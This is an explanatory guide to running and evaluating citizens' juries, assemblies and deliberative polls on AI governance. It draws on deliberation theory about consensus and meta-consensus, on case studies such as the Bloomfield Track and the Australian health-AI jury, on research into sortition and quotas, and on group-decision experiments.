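# How to run and judge public deliberation on AI when reasonable people disagree

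## What these deliberations are, and why some do not seek early agreement

Public deliberation is organised discussion in which members of the public learn about an issue, hear each other's reasons and then say what they think should happen. Governments, companies and researchers use it to ask people how to use and govern artificial intelligence, for instance whether a welfare office may let software decide claims or what a chatbot should refuse to do. The results are usually advisory. Unlike respondents to an ordinary survey, participants get time, evidence and argument before they answer.

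Many of these exercises are mini-publics, groups of ordinary people usually chosen by lottery to resemble a larger population. A citizens' jury is a small mini-public, typically of 25 to 35 people, who hear evidence over several days and write recommendations. A citizens' assembly does similar work with 40 to 150 people over several weekends. In a deliberative poll, the organisers survey participants before and after they discuss the issue and question experts. The participants don't draft a joint statement, and the result is the distribution of their opinions after discussion. Online exercises are less structured. People write short statements or vote on other people's, often without talking to each other, and the organisers get a map of who agrees with whom.

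The format itself pushes a deliberation towards agreement or away from it. A jury has to write something, so someone must decide what happens to members who will not sign it, whereas a poll can just report the split.

Organisers could also have the interested parties negotiate. In a short note on a workshop with professional mediators, the political theorist John Dryzek argued against relying on that alone, because the parties' separate interests do not add up to the public interest and a deal among those in the room can shift burdens onto people outside it. He thought lay citizens might be more willing to argue about the general good. But he also held that a decision needs the assent of the committed partisans to be legitimate, and noted that public managers in Britain had used citizen panels to sideline established interest groups.

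### Values, beliefs and preferences

Suppose a jury's remit, the question it has to answer, is whether a welfare office should let an AI system decide benefit claims. One juror says yes because she cares most about people getting their money quickly and believes the system makes fewer mistakes than overworked clerks. Another says no. He also cares about speed, but he cares more that claimants can explain themselves to a human being, and he doubts the error figures. Each juror's position consists of a preference about what to do and the values and factual beliefs that support it. The two jurors hold the same values, but they differ about a fact and in weighting, meaning how much importance each gives one value relative to another in this decision.

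Because a position has these separate parts, "agreement" can mean several things. *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2006) distinguishes three kinds of consensus, each with a weaker "meta" counterpart.

| | Values | Beliefs | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Consensus** | Normative: agreement on which values should come first | Epistemic: agreement on what a policy would do | Preference: agreement on what to do |
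| **Meta-consensus** | Agreement that the disputed values are legitimate | Agreement that the disputed beliefs are credible | Agreement on the nature of the disputed choice |

The bottom row requires much less of people. Someone can accept that it is legitimate to want a hearing before a human being and still put speed first. She can also find a belief credible, meaning that she thinks a sensible person could hold it, without holding it herself. The belief also has to be relevant to the question. Agreement on the nature of the choice covers which options are acceptable and how they relate to each other.

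Meta-consensus on values may already be fairly common. Dryzek and Niemeyer cite the psychologist Milton Rokeach's finding that people mostly endorse the same basic values in the abstract but rank them differently. If that is right, one job of deliberation is to uncover a shared recognition that campaigners have hidden by portraying their opponents' values as illegitimate. Their example is James Watt, a former US Secretary of the Interior, who tried to distinguish between Americans and environmentalists.

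### The Bloomfield Track

Dryzek and Niemeyer's worked example is the Bloomfield Track, a crude road through World Heritage rainforest in the far north-east of Australia. Officially the road serves an isolated community, though most of its users are tourists. They describe three groups with different views of the road.

| Group | Value they put first | Belief about the road | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
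| Pragmatists | The community's needs | It benefits the community | Keep it |
| Preservationists | The environment | It harms the environment | Close it |
| Optimists | The environment, though the community matters too | It benefits the environment | Keep it |

Preservationists and Optimists put the same value first but want opposite things, because they disagree about the road's effects. Optimists thought that tourism might make more people care about the rainforest. Pragmatists want the same thing as Optimists, though they rank the values differently. All three groups accept both values as legitimate, so there is a normative meta-consensus even though they don't all agree on any single item in the table.

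The groups came from a real jury, which *The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) describes in more detail. Twelve people, fewer than on most juries now, met for four days in 2000. Before and after, each ranked five options for a road: seal it, upgrade it with gravel, stabilise its steep slopes, leave it as a four-wheel-drive track, or close it. At the start, four jurors put stabilising first, three leaving it alone, two sealing, two closing and one gravel. At the end, seven put closing first, three leaving it alone and two stabilising. Most jurors had ended up at one end of the range rather than in the middle.

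The jurors' beliefs changed, but their values hardly did. Two claims had dominated the public argument, that erosion from the track was destroying coral reefs offshore and that residents needed the track for access. When they rated each claim separately, all twelve jurors agreed with both before deliberating and with neither afterwards. They worried instead that an open road would bring houses and businesses into the rainforest. They also considered an existing inland route and came to see the track as useful mainly for tourism, which a better surface might spoil. Many had assumed at first that either the community or the forest had to lose, but fewer thought so by the end.

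The jurors also changed their view of what they were choosing between, which can make a vote harder to manipulate. With three or more options, one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, so whoever sets the order of the votes can pick the winner. This can't happen if everyone lines the options up in the same way, say from most vehicle access to least, and likes each option less the further it lies from their favourite. One juror began with closure first and a sealed road second, which does not fit this pattern. The number of jurors who fitted it barely changed, from nine of the twelve beforehand to ten afterwards. But by the end the jurors saw the choice as closing the road or keeping it open in some form, and with only two options the order of the votes can't affect the result.

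This case calls for caution because it was one jury of twelve, and Niemeyer and Dryzek say that firmer conclusions would need larger numbers. They also sort the jurors into four groups, where the earlier paper has three, and the Optimists put the environment first in the 2006 paper but the community first in the 2007 one. The groups are the researchers' interpretation of how jurors sorted 42 statements, and another interpretation is possible. Some disagreement survived the discussion, but the jurors came much closer on what to do without becoming much more alike in outlook. The average correlation between two jurors' rankings of the options rose from 0.13 to 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings, while the correlation between their values and beliefs rose only from 0.45 to 0.52. By the end, jurors with similar values and beliefs also ranked the options similarly. The Deliberative Reason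 Index, a later measure of deliberation, tests for this match.

### Should deliberation aim at consensus?

The philosopher Joshua Cohen made the best-known case for consensus in 1989, when he wrote that an outcome is democratically legitimate only if it could be "the object of free and reasoned agreement among equals". The idea goes back to Rousseau, who thought people could obey collective decisions and stay free if each of them wanted those decisions. Jürgen Habermas likewise holds that a law's legitimacy depends on whether all citizens could agree to it in a properly set up discussion. He uses this ideal as a standard for judging real meetings, though he does not expect them to end in such agreement. The standard requires that the better argument win, that no one make threats, and that everyone have an equal chance to speak and to question the agenda.

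This ideal is harder to drop than it looks. Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer point out in *The consensus paradox* that anyone who gives a reason for a view is trying to persuade the listener, and that if everyone succeeded, the result would be consensus. People who had no hope of persuading each other would have little reason to deliberate before voting.

According to Dryzek and Niemeyer, Iris Marion Young objects that seeking agreement burdens some people more than others. Appeals to unity ask people to put their particular concerns aside, which is harder for those whose interests do not already pass for the common good. The approved style of speech similarly favours the kind of argument that comes easily to well-educated and well-off men, and discounts personal stories. Radical groups in the 1970s that decided everything by consensus had a cruder version of the problem, because members could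 not dissent and so the informal bullying stayed hidden.

In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, Chantal Mouffe (2000) denies that a fully inclusive consensus is possible. She calls every consensus "a temporary result of a provisional hegemony", meaning that one side has won for now and the settlement leaves something out. Habermas treats the obstacles to ideal discussion as practical, but Mouffe thinks they are inherent, because people reason from within particular ways of life and would have nothing to reason with if they left those behind. She wants democratic politics to turn enemies into adversaries, people whose ideas we fight but whose right to defend them we don't question.

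Cohen grants part of this. In *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, he says that in his model and in Habermas's "inequalities in power are stipulated away". That is a reasonable assumption in a theory, but it doesn't help a jury in which a retired barrister does most of the talking.

Meta-consensus is meant to satisfy both camps. Dryzek and Niemeyer rewrite Cohen's formula so that a decision is legitimate to the degree that free and reasoned meta-consensus shapes it, even if people disagree about the decision itself. The marginalised participants Young writes about need not give up a value to take part. Mouffe's adversary is roughly someone whose values the other side accepts as part of the argument.

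The best test they offer is a dialogue on HIV and AIDS policy in Colorado in the early 1990s. Some 60 to 70 people met with a mediator, at first monthly and then weekly, to advise the state government. They included gay activists, people with AIDS and fundamentalist Christians who campaigned against gay rights. In 1992, Colorado voters had just passed a measure that barred state and local government from explicitly protecting the civil rights of gay men and lesbians. One activist refused to go on until the group treated AIDS as a matter of public health instead of a moral issue, but to the fundamentalists it was entirely a moral issue. Everybody wanted fewer deaths, but that shared aim did not break the impasse.

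The activists and fundamentalists reached agreement after slowly recognizing that neither side would convert the other. Their written agreement stated that prevention methods for communities with a range of moral perspectives need to be "appropriate to that range of moral perspectives". It included moral education in schools, which the activists disliked, and sexually explicit material for the gay community, which the fundamentalists disliked. Afterwards, a conversation about whether being gay was a lifestyle choice seemed about to turn into a heated argument, and the mediator suggested that everyone go home.

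This is impressive policymaking, and it shows that people can recognise each other's values without much liking or respect. But it only partly answers Young, because the activists had to treat as legitimate, for this purpose, the values of people who still wanted the state to deny them protection. It is not obvious that the two sides made equal sacrifices.

A political campaign can also produce meta-consensus. Before an Australian deliberative poll on whether to become a republic, participants already largely agreed on how to order the options along a scale. Dryzek and Niemeyer suspect that politicians had shaped this agreement: an alliance of monarchists and republicans who wanted a directly elected president had branded the proposal on offer a "politician's republic", so people ordered the options by how elitist they seemed. After deliberation, they ordered them from monarchy to republic.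 Their preferences were equally structured before and after, so measuring only the amount of structure would have missed the change.

Mouffe's objection still applies, because somebody has to decide which values are legitimate and may do so to suit themselves. Dryzek and Niemeyer reply that people can treat that decision as provisional, especially where identities clash, but that a group which reopens its terms every time will never decide anything. Knops (2012) proposes combining Mouffe's view with deliberative theory. If she drops her claim that rational consensus is impossible in principle, conflict becomes a stage of deliberation on the way to a less partial agreement. That claim, however, is central to her argument. Organisers do not have to settle this dispute, since both accounts give them reason to record who disagreed and why.

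Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, describes a still more modest kind of settlement, the incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do without reconciling their reasons. Pragmatists and Optimists have one when they both say "keep the road", and so do most parties to a successful mediation. The word "consensus" causes confusion here because theorists of deliberation use it to mean agreement on both the action and the reasons for it, as Dryzek explained in his note, while mediators use it to mean only a course of action that everyone can live with.

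Whether agreements of Sunstein's kind last is an open question. Niemeyer and Dryzek expect them to break down when the facts or the framing shift. They cite the Bloomfield jury, where people who had agreed, for different reasons, to keep the road no longer agreed after discussing it. Advocates of mediation reply that in their experience such agreements hold. Both observations can be right if an agreement's durability depends on whether the parties have examined each other's reasons. The Bloomfield participants had not done so before the jury, while the participants in Colorado had done so for months.

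Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson start from conflicts, such as the one over abortion, in which they expect people to keep disagreeing about basic moral principles. They argue that citizens in that situation owe each other reciprocity, which means giving reasons that their opponents can recognise as reasons and looking for a resolution that each can justify to the other while the disagreement continues. Dryzek and Niemeyer accept this principle but object that Gutmann and Thompson also use it to derive how particular disputes should be resolved, which is for the participants to decide.

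### Which positions are reasonable, and who decides

In a mini-public, a position is reasonable if the other participants accept its values as legitimate and its factual beliefs as credible, even if they do not share them. Other definitions require more. John Rawls counted people as reasonable if they were committed to basic liberal principles, which makes it unsurprising that reasonable people end up endorsing those principles. Cohen's test, in a passage that Mouffe quotes, is whether people defend their proposals with considerations that others, as free and equal, have reason to accept.

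Letting participants judge which views are reasonable prevents a theorist from biasing the outcome, but if thirty jurors all find a view ridiculous, it counts as unreasonable whatever its merits. Constitutions and courts therefore set some limits from outside, and organisers set others, often without saying so, when they choose the remit and the witnesses.

Dryzek and Niemeyer exclude Nazi values, crackpot science and preferences for the suffering of others. They also take seven tests for a legitimate value from Mouffe, Young and the political theorist William Connolly. These include that the value is not dogmatic, does not feed on resentment, does not deny other people's identity and does not entail their subordination. The tests are demanding. Dryzek and Niemeyer counted three that the Colorado agreement passed, and they still think the agreement was worth having.

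A deliberation can accept too many views as legitimate. If American civil rights activists had accepted racist values as one legitimate view among several, they would have weakened their own case. Martin Luther King Jr. appealed instead to the Declaration of Independence and the Bill of Rights, which white Southerners also claimed as theirs. He found common ground with his opponents this way without conceding the point at issue.

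Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest judging beliefs by their source and excluding claims that rest only on research done or funded by partisans. They would exclude climate scepticism financed by fossil fuel companies, and also the Worldwatch Institute's consistently alarmist science. They would admit residents who report illness near a polluted site even when epidemiological studies do not confirm it, because the residents began with cases of illness, whereas the companies began with an interest and then looked for evidence. A partisan source is a better reason for suspicion than for automatic exclusion. Interested parties are sometimes right, and AI developers run many of the tests on their own models, so a jury that refused all such evidence would know much less about the systems it was judging.

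Some positions are still better than others. Pluralism here means that several values are worth pursuing and that no single ranking of them is correct for every decision. Relativism holds that there is no standard by which to call any position mistaken. The Bloomfield jurors were pluralists in practice, since they stayed divided over the road but still rejected the claim about the reef. Even Mouffe rejects what she calls "total pluralism". She demands that whoever sets the limits admit to making a political decision rather than present it as a requirement of reason.

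### What makes an agreement early

An agreement is early if people reach it before they have heard the reasons. A jury can properly agree on the first morning about a point that everyone already understands. But if two members have objections and have never spoken, agreement is too early even on the fourth day.

Agreement tends to end the search for reasons. Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer describe three ways this could happen: people stop producing new arguments, they forget the old ones because nobody makes them defend their view, and they grow reluctant to dissent. For the third, they cite Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people gave wrong answers to trivial questions after hearing everyone else give them. Their paper sets out a hypothesis and ways to test it. The hypothesis covers every kind of consensus, including the well-reasoned kind, but a group that agrees late has at least produced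 some arguments first.

Before the Bloomfield jury began, ten of its twelve members most favoured an option that kept the road open, and seven ranked closure last. A facilitator looking for common ground would have found it at once, most likely in stabilising the slopes, which beat every other option head to head. But that agreement would have rested on two claims, about the reef and about access, that the same twelve people rejected after looking into them.

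## Setting the question, the participants and the evidence

Participants can defend a position only if the remit allows it. Suppose organisers ask a jury how a welfare office should introduce AI. A juror who wants no AI there has to challenge the question before she can argue for her position, and a facilitator short of time may treat her as off topic. Organisers also narrow the range of positions when they choose the members and witnesses, usually before any participant has spoken.

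### Three ways to ask

A remit can be a yes-or-no question, a choice among fixed options, or a request for conditions. The three forms might look like this for the welfare office.

| Form | Example | What participants can express | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Should AI decide benefit claims? | Outright support or opposition | People who would accept AI with safeguards have to pick a side |
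| Fixed options | Should AI decide claims, advise a clerk, or have no role? | A ranking that organisers can count and compare | Nobody can choose an option that the organisers left out |
| Conditions | Under what circumstances, if any, should AI decide claims? | Requirements, including ones so strict that they amount to refusal | People can agree on a requirement and disagree about whether any system meets it |

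A yes-or-no question suits a decision with two possible outcomes, but participants often won't answer with a plain yes or no. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) mentions two British juries that considered whether AI should explain its decisions even if that made it less accurate. The question was general, but the jurors put accuracy first only in health care.

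Fixed options make it easy to measure how views change, because people can rank the same list before and after they talk. Asking people for conditions allows more varied answers, though the wording still matters. One British jury discussed "under what conditions, if any" automated decisions are appropriate. Another panel discussed "what is or isn't OK" in the use of biometric technologies, which identify people from features such as their faces. The second wording prompts participants to name prohibitions as directly as permissions.

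The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, advises organisers to frame the question in a clear, non-leading way. Frost, Aquino and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods*, accept that no framing is completely neutral. They aim for one that is suitably broad and influenced as little as possible by people with a stake in the outcome. A simple check is to ask committed people on each side whether the draft question lets them give their honest answer.

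### The Australian jury on AI in health care

In March and April 2023, a research centre at the University of Wollongong asked a national jury "under what circumstances, if any," Australian health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. The centre's earlier juries were mostly half the size or smaller, and their members chose from a list of options and gave reasons. The 2023 jurors wrote their recommendations from scratch.

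Carter, Aquino and Carolan (2024) report in *Supplementary methods and results* that the question was about diagnostic and screening AI because their grant was for research on that topic. The team then spent several months discussing the wording with the expert witnesses and a reference group from industry, regulation, consumer organisations and clinical practice. They also gave jurors four prompts: the most important issues they had heard about, the benefits, the harms, and what to do about biased or unfair results. Two of the jury's ten categories of recommendation follow those prompts closely, one on balancing benefits and harms and the other on fairness and bias.

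The invitation letter left "if any" out of the question, which became how "we use artificial intelligence to check for diseases" and who should make that decision. The letter did describe real worries about AI, but an outright opponent of AI could reasonably have concluded that the main decision had already been made.

The jury lasted 18 days. Over the first 15, each juror spent at least six hours online, watching talks, questioning experts and writing to other jurors on a message board. The jurors then spent three days together in Sydney, where they drafted recommendations in small groups, brought them to the whole jury, revised them and voted. A recommendation needed the support of at least 24 jurors. Thirty people started, and 28 took part in the final deliberations after two fell ill.

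The jurors made 15 recommendations. The first two called for a national charter for AI in health care and an independent body to manage it. Others would require health workers to be trained before they use a system, and would require monitoring and reporting of how systems perform. To be approved, an AI system would have to do at least as well as current standard care. The jurors wanted all Australians to have a right of access to AI in health care, and patients to be able to refuse it. They also asked for independent research, representative training data and a funded programme of public education, and encouraged the use of open-source software.

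A question about conditions lets supporters and opponents of AI work on one answer, as with the rule about matching current care. A juror who is keen on AI can vote for the rule because she expects good systems to pass, while a sceptic can vote for it because he expects many to fail. Neither has to persuade the other about AI in general, and a regulator gets a requirement it can apply.

But the same vote doesn't show where the jurors disagreed. Thirteen of the 15 recommendations were unanimous, but agreeing on a standard doesn't show whether the jurors thought any existing system met it. The requirement that benefits outweigh harms leaves even more undecided. In discussion, jurors hoped for faster diagnosis and better access to care in rural areas, and feared losing human contact and doctors' skills. Someone still has to decide how much lost contact a faster diagnosis is worth. A final vote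 on one or two named systems would have revealed some of these differences.

The recorded dissent was narrow. Two jurors worried about extending a right of access beyond citizens and residents. One objected to making diverse training data mandatory, because specialised data might serve minority patients better. Carter and colleagues point out that this juror shared the others' commitment to equity but disagreed about how to achieve it.

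The jurors also went beyond their remit, writing many recommendations about AI in health care generally. The lead facilitator supported this, and the organisers consider it normal for a jury to change its agenda somewhat. That freedom protects participants from a badly framed question. But these jurors had heard evidence mainly about screening and diagnosis, so their broader recommendations rest on less evidence. The organisers also ran short of time for drafting, and Carter and colleagues suggest that a somewhat less open remit might help.

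A single jury could have reached an unusual result by chance, but an Irish jury on AI in health care offers a partial check. Silicon Republic's *Citizens' jury wants an AI healthcare regulator in Ireland* (2025) reports that its 24 members made 25 recommendations and also asked for an independent regulator. According to TechCentral.ie's *Citizens jury calls for regulation in AI for healthcare* (2025), they endorsed early, low-risk use of AI tools that humans monitor. Two juries in different countries therefore gave conditional approval and wanted a new public body.

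The Wollongong team used the form again in *The National Australian Citizens' Jury on using genomics in newborn bloodspot screening* (Carter and Aquino, 2025), asking under what circumstances, if any, Australia should use genomics in its newborn screening programme "to ensure the program remains trustworthy and effective". The added clause gives jurors a standard for judging the answer. It also puts a parent who mainly objects to the state holding a baby's genome at a disadvantage, because she has to present that objection as a point about trust.

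### Who gets a seat

Most organisers choose members by sortition (selection by lottery) in two stages. They first invite a random sample of the population. As *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains, some groups accept far more often than others, so the volunteers are usually unrepresentative. Organisers then hold a second lottery to pick the panel from the volunteers, under quotas for characteristics such as age and education.

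For the Australian jury, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit recruiter, wrote to 6,000 randomly chosen households. Only 109 eligible people (1.8%) replied. An algorithm chose 31 of them to match the population on gender, age, ancestry, education and place of residence, and withdrawals and a replacement brought the number to 30. Each juror received A$1,015 plus travel and accommodation. The match was good but not exact, as 11 of the 30 (37%) had a university degree, compared with 26% of the population.

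The organisers excluded clinicians and people who work on AI, to keep out professional interests. They also excluded anyone who could not speak English in a group, although such patients may be among those a badly trained system serves worst. Mailing lists can also leave people out. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) cites evidence that postal lists under-represent rural areas and non-English-speaking households, among others. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) shows that some groups dropped out more than others across 25 American and Canadian assemblies, so a panel that meets its quotas at the start may no longer meet them by the end.

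Even a panel that perfectly matches the public's demographics may not reproduce the public's range of opinion. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) tested this with climate change in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*. They treated 1,151 British survey respondents as a miniature public, repeatedly drew panels of 40 from it by different methods, and compared each panel's spread of concern about the climate with the full group's.

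| How they drew the panel | Average number of the 40 seats held by people at the "wrong" level of concern |
|---|---|
| Simple random draw | 3.8 |
| Quotas for seven demographic characteristics | 3.8 |
| Demographic and party quotas | 3.6 |
| Demographic, party and climate-concern quotas | 1.4 |

In the simulation, demographic quotas did no better than chance, and party quotas hardly helped, even though party is related to climate concern. Real panels could do worse, because people can decline an invitation, which the simulation did not allow.

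Kalayci and colleagues also asked people which of two invented assembly members would represent them better. Party and climate concern affected their choices more than any demographic characteristic did. One respondent did not care about a representative's background, "just whether they agree with my views". Others wanted someone who listens well, a quality that is hard to select for with quotas.

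Some organisers already balance participants by attitude. *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026) describes a British panel on energy use that the Sortition Foundation selected partly by political views and concern about climate change, because assemblies that leave out political views have ended up politically lopsided. For AI, organisers would first need to know what the public thinks. *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, from the EPFL AI Center at a technical university in Lausanne, combines the proposals of 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland with a survey of 734 residents that the centre ran before the assembly met. The assembly's recruiters balanced their 7,000 random addresses by age group and sex, but a survey like this could also show organisers what mix of attitudes to aim for.

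Attitude quotas have drawbacks. A person's attitude to AI can depend on how it is used, so the same person may welcome it in a hospital and oppose it in a police force. Applicants can misstate their views to improve their chances, and organisers cannot check an opinion as they can check an age. Members who know they hold a "sceptic's seat" may feel they have to stay sceptical. The best compromise is probably to ask every volunteer one or two questions about the specific use under discussion, use the answers alongside demographic quotas, and not tell members which category they filled.

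A panel that matches the population may still include very few of the people a system affects most. Organisers can send extra invitations to groups that rarely reply, but this only brings those groups up to their share of the population. The Australian jury had one Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander member, which matched the population but left one person to speak for many different communities.

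Organisers can instead give an affected group, such as benefit claimants on a welfare jury, more seats than its share of the population. The panel then hears more from people with direct experience, but it no longer resembles the public, which matters if it votes. Any five of the 28 Australian jurors could have blocked a recommendation, so a few extra seats can change a result. If organisers oversample, they should report the group's votes separately. In a deliberative poll, they can also weight the answers back to population shares.

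### When AI helps to run the discussion

Software can now summarise contributions, moderate and translate. Organisers have good reasons to want this help, but it may also change who takes part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, showed 1,850 people in Germany descriptions of tasks in an online deliberation, such as selecting participants or checking facts. Each respondent read six descriptions, with three tasks randomly assigned to AI and three to humans. After each one, respondents rated their interest in taking part and the quality they expected.

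When humans did the task, 47.4% of people were willing to take part, compared with 40.0% when AI did it. The share who expected good deliberation fell from 56.9% to 47.5%. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this an "AI penalty". It was larger among people who saw AI as risky, and small or absent among those who saw large benefits in it. General attitudes to technology made no difference. Of the 761 people who had ruled out an AI-run session at least once, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason.

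If an AI moderator put some people off joining, it would skew a panel on AI more than one on housing, because the people most likely to stay away hold one of the views that a panel on AI is supposed to hear. In an invented example, half the public is wary of AI and 2% of each half would normally accept an invitation. If an AI moderator cut acceptance among the wary to 1.5%, they would make up only 43% of the volunteers. Quotas for age or education would probably not correct this, because views on AI do not divide by age or education.

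The size of the effect in practice is uncertain. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note that their respondents were reacting to a hypothetical invitation, that other countries may differ, and that attitudes may change as people get used to AI. People who have tried AI facilitation may also like it more than those who have only read about it, but people invited to a real panel also have to decide from a description. Until there is better evidence, organisers of a panel on AI should use human facilitators, or at least ask volunteers about their attitude to AI before choosing among them.

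### Evidence that experts dispute and that soon goes out of date

The Australian jury heard from four experts. The first explained what AI is and how it works in health care, and the second explained how screening and diagnosis work now. The third presented AI's benefits, and the fourth presented its risks. Each recorded a talk of 10 to 15 minutes, and the other three reviewed the draft. After ten days, jurors listed what they still did not know, and the researchers looked for sources to fill the gaps. The experts also answered questions online and in person.

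Having opposed witnesses check each other's drafts is an easy way to catch errors and exaggeration, but they may also remove the interesting disputes from the script. These four witnesses had a good deal in common, since all were university academics and co-authors of the study. The OECD's criteria, which Frost and colleagues adapt, go further. Under them, stakeholders with diverse views should review the design, and experts in the policy area should advise on the evidence. For AI, these people could include a developer and someone harmed by an automated decision.

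When experts disagree, jurors need to know whether the dispute is about the evidence or about what is acceptable. Two radiologists may give different error rates for a system because they tested it on different patients. Jurors should then see both figures, the reason for the gap and what result would change each expert's mind. If the radiologists accept the same error rate but disagree about whether it is tolerable, their expertise gives them no special authority on that question, and the jurors should decide it themselves.

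The examples participants are given can bias the evidence as much as the witnesses can. Jurors in the Australian study read four case studies, and Carter and colleagues accept that others might have led to different judgements. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, a page from a research centre on democracy, describes a deliberative poll on AI in the public sector that used three cases, about placing refugees, a welfare-to-work programme and parole. Participants became more supportive of AI overall after learning about these cases. The poll had a control group, which helps to rule out a general shift in public opinion but cannot show that the case descriptions were even-handed or that three other cases would have had the same effect.

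Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. The Australian jury finished in April 2023 and its results appeared in May 2024, and in that time a claim about what AI cannot do could become false. Organisers can date every such claim and ask witnesses to recheck it just before the panel meets. They can also ask jurors which of their conclusions would change if the system made half as many errors.

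Well-written conditions stay useful longer than verdicts. The jurors' rule that AI must match current care applies however good AI is, while their worry that AI cannot synthesise information as humans do depends heavily on what AI could do in 2023.

Another solution is to keep the panel going. The report behind the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent citizens' assembly on AI for the UK. Such a body could revisit a question when the facts change, but it would have to keep recruiting new members. The British energy panel, for example, had to recruit seven replacements partway through.

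### A system that does not exist yet

In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) describe and criticise a Brussels jury that they helped to design. Its purpose was to gather residents' views on an AI system before anyone had built it. In the scenario, software would decide which households got electricity during a brownout, when there is not enough for everyone. Online and street campaigns produced 100 volunteers, and an algorithm picked 20. Fourteen came to the first of three eight-hour sessions, 12 to the second and nine to the last. Two academics, a computer scientist and a legal scholar, gave expert evidence.

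The jurors wrote utopian or dystopian short stories about a future with the system, which the organisers had illustrated with an AI image generator. In another exercise, they decided which of two invented households should have priority for power. This began as a game but became emotional, with jurors appealing to solidarity and the needs of vulnerable people. Ordinary discussions of "fairness in AI" are rarely that specific. These exercises also took place early enough to influence the design, whereas organisers often consult the public only when it is too late to do more than fix problems.

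But the scenario assumed that AI would do the rationing. The organisers had told facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether to use AI at all, because the research project was about AI. One juror complained afterwards that there was "no debate about if AI is necessary". The question still came up indirectly when the household exercise led participants to think that some of these choices might be too complex for an AI system.

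Jurors also kept asking what data the system would use and how it would decide, and nobody could tell them. They ended with seven principles, which Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit look much like experts' lists. The principles also conflict. One requires the system to guarantee everyone's primary needs, which may be impossible in a serious shortage. Another requires it to favour disadvantaged households, while a third requires it to collect as little data as possible, though it needs data to identify those households.

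A better scenario would start with the electricity shortage and offer several ways to share the supply, such as an AI system, a human operator and a fixed rota. Each description would give the same details about speed, errors and appeals, and jurors could propose other methods. They might accept AI in place of a human operator but prefer the rota to both. Jurors could not record that preference under the Brussels remit.

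## Recording each participant's view before the group discusses it

Once a jury has its remit and evidence, the organisers have to decide whether members will privately write down their views before discussing them. Without that record, nobody can tell afterwards who changed their mind, and a view that a member drops in the first ten minutes is lost. Much of the evidence on whether writing first also improves the discussion comes from experiments in which small groups choose between invented job candidates.

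### Groups that discuss what everyone already knows

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to pick the best of three candidates for student body president. Based on an earlier sample's ratings, Candidate A had eight good points, and B and C had four each. In some groups, every member read all the information about the candidates. In others, the researchers split the information so that each member saw a misleading part.

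| Candidate | Full description | What each member read |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 good points, 4 neutral, 4 bad | 2 good, 4 neutral, 4 bad |
| B | 4 good, 8 neutral, 4 bad | 4 good, 5 neutral, 1 bad |
| C | 4 good, 8 neutral, 4 bad | 1 good, 8 neutral, 1 bad |

Each of the four members held a different two of A's eight good points, so together they had them all. The researchers had also warned everyone that other members' sheets might differ. Any group could have discovered A's merits by comparing notes, but few did. A won in 83% of the 18 groups whose members had read everything and in 18% of the 38 groups whose information was split among members. In the version shown above, support for B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% afterwards.

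Stasser and Titus's explanation is that a fact known to four people is more likely to come up than a fact known to one, and that people mostly mention facts in favour of the candidate they already prefer. Memory tests fit this account. After the discussion, members of the split groups remembered more of the winner's good points, which most of them had known all along, but not significantly more of the facts against him. Seven split groups did choose A, and all seven started with at least two members who favoured A.

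Psychologists now call this kind of task a hidden profile. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, Lu and colleagues pooled 65 studies of such tasks and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision in them than when all members had all the information.

Every student in the 1985 experiment privately wrote down a preference before the discussion, so a private record does not by itself make people share what they know.

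### Announcing preferences, and having different ones

Many meetings open with each person saying where they stand. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, tested whether this makes decisions worse. In three of their four experiments, some participants received invented reports of their fellow group members' preferences, and others received none. Those who received none were more likely to find the best candidate. The reports seem to have made decisions worse by reducing the attention people paid to the information that followed. This happened even when one of the reported preferences was for the best candidate.

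The fourth experiment produced the same result face to face, with 180 students in 60 groups of three. Mojzisch told Jarrett that 90% of group discussions begin with members sharing their initial preferences (*Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences*, 2010).

Groups tend to decide better when their members start with different preferences. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) had 135 groups of three choose one of four pilots for an airline. All 19 groups whose members had full information chose the best pilot. For the other 116 groups, the researchers gave each person only part of the information, asked each privately for a preference, and used the answers to form the groups.

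| Members' preferences before discussion | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same inferior pilot | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and nobody preferred the best pilot | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one member preferred the best pilot | 26 of 42 (62%) |

The middle row is the most interesting because everyone in those groups started out wrong, yet the groups still did better than those that agreed. Groups with some disagreement talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available information, while the others talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. One group that agreed from the start compared preferences, found they matched, and chose that pilot without mentioning any facts about the candidates. A lone dissenter raised the success rate as much as a three-way split did.

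The assignment to groups was only partly random, since the researchers had to work with participants' existing preferences. Even with disagreement, about three quarters of the groups in the middle row chose badly.

An organiser can apply both findings by collecting views privately and seating people who differ at the same table, as the researchers did, then having each table start with evidence and reasons before anyone announces a verdict. This is an inference from separate experiments, but it is easy to try.

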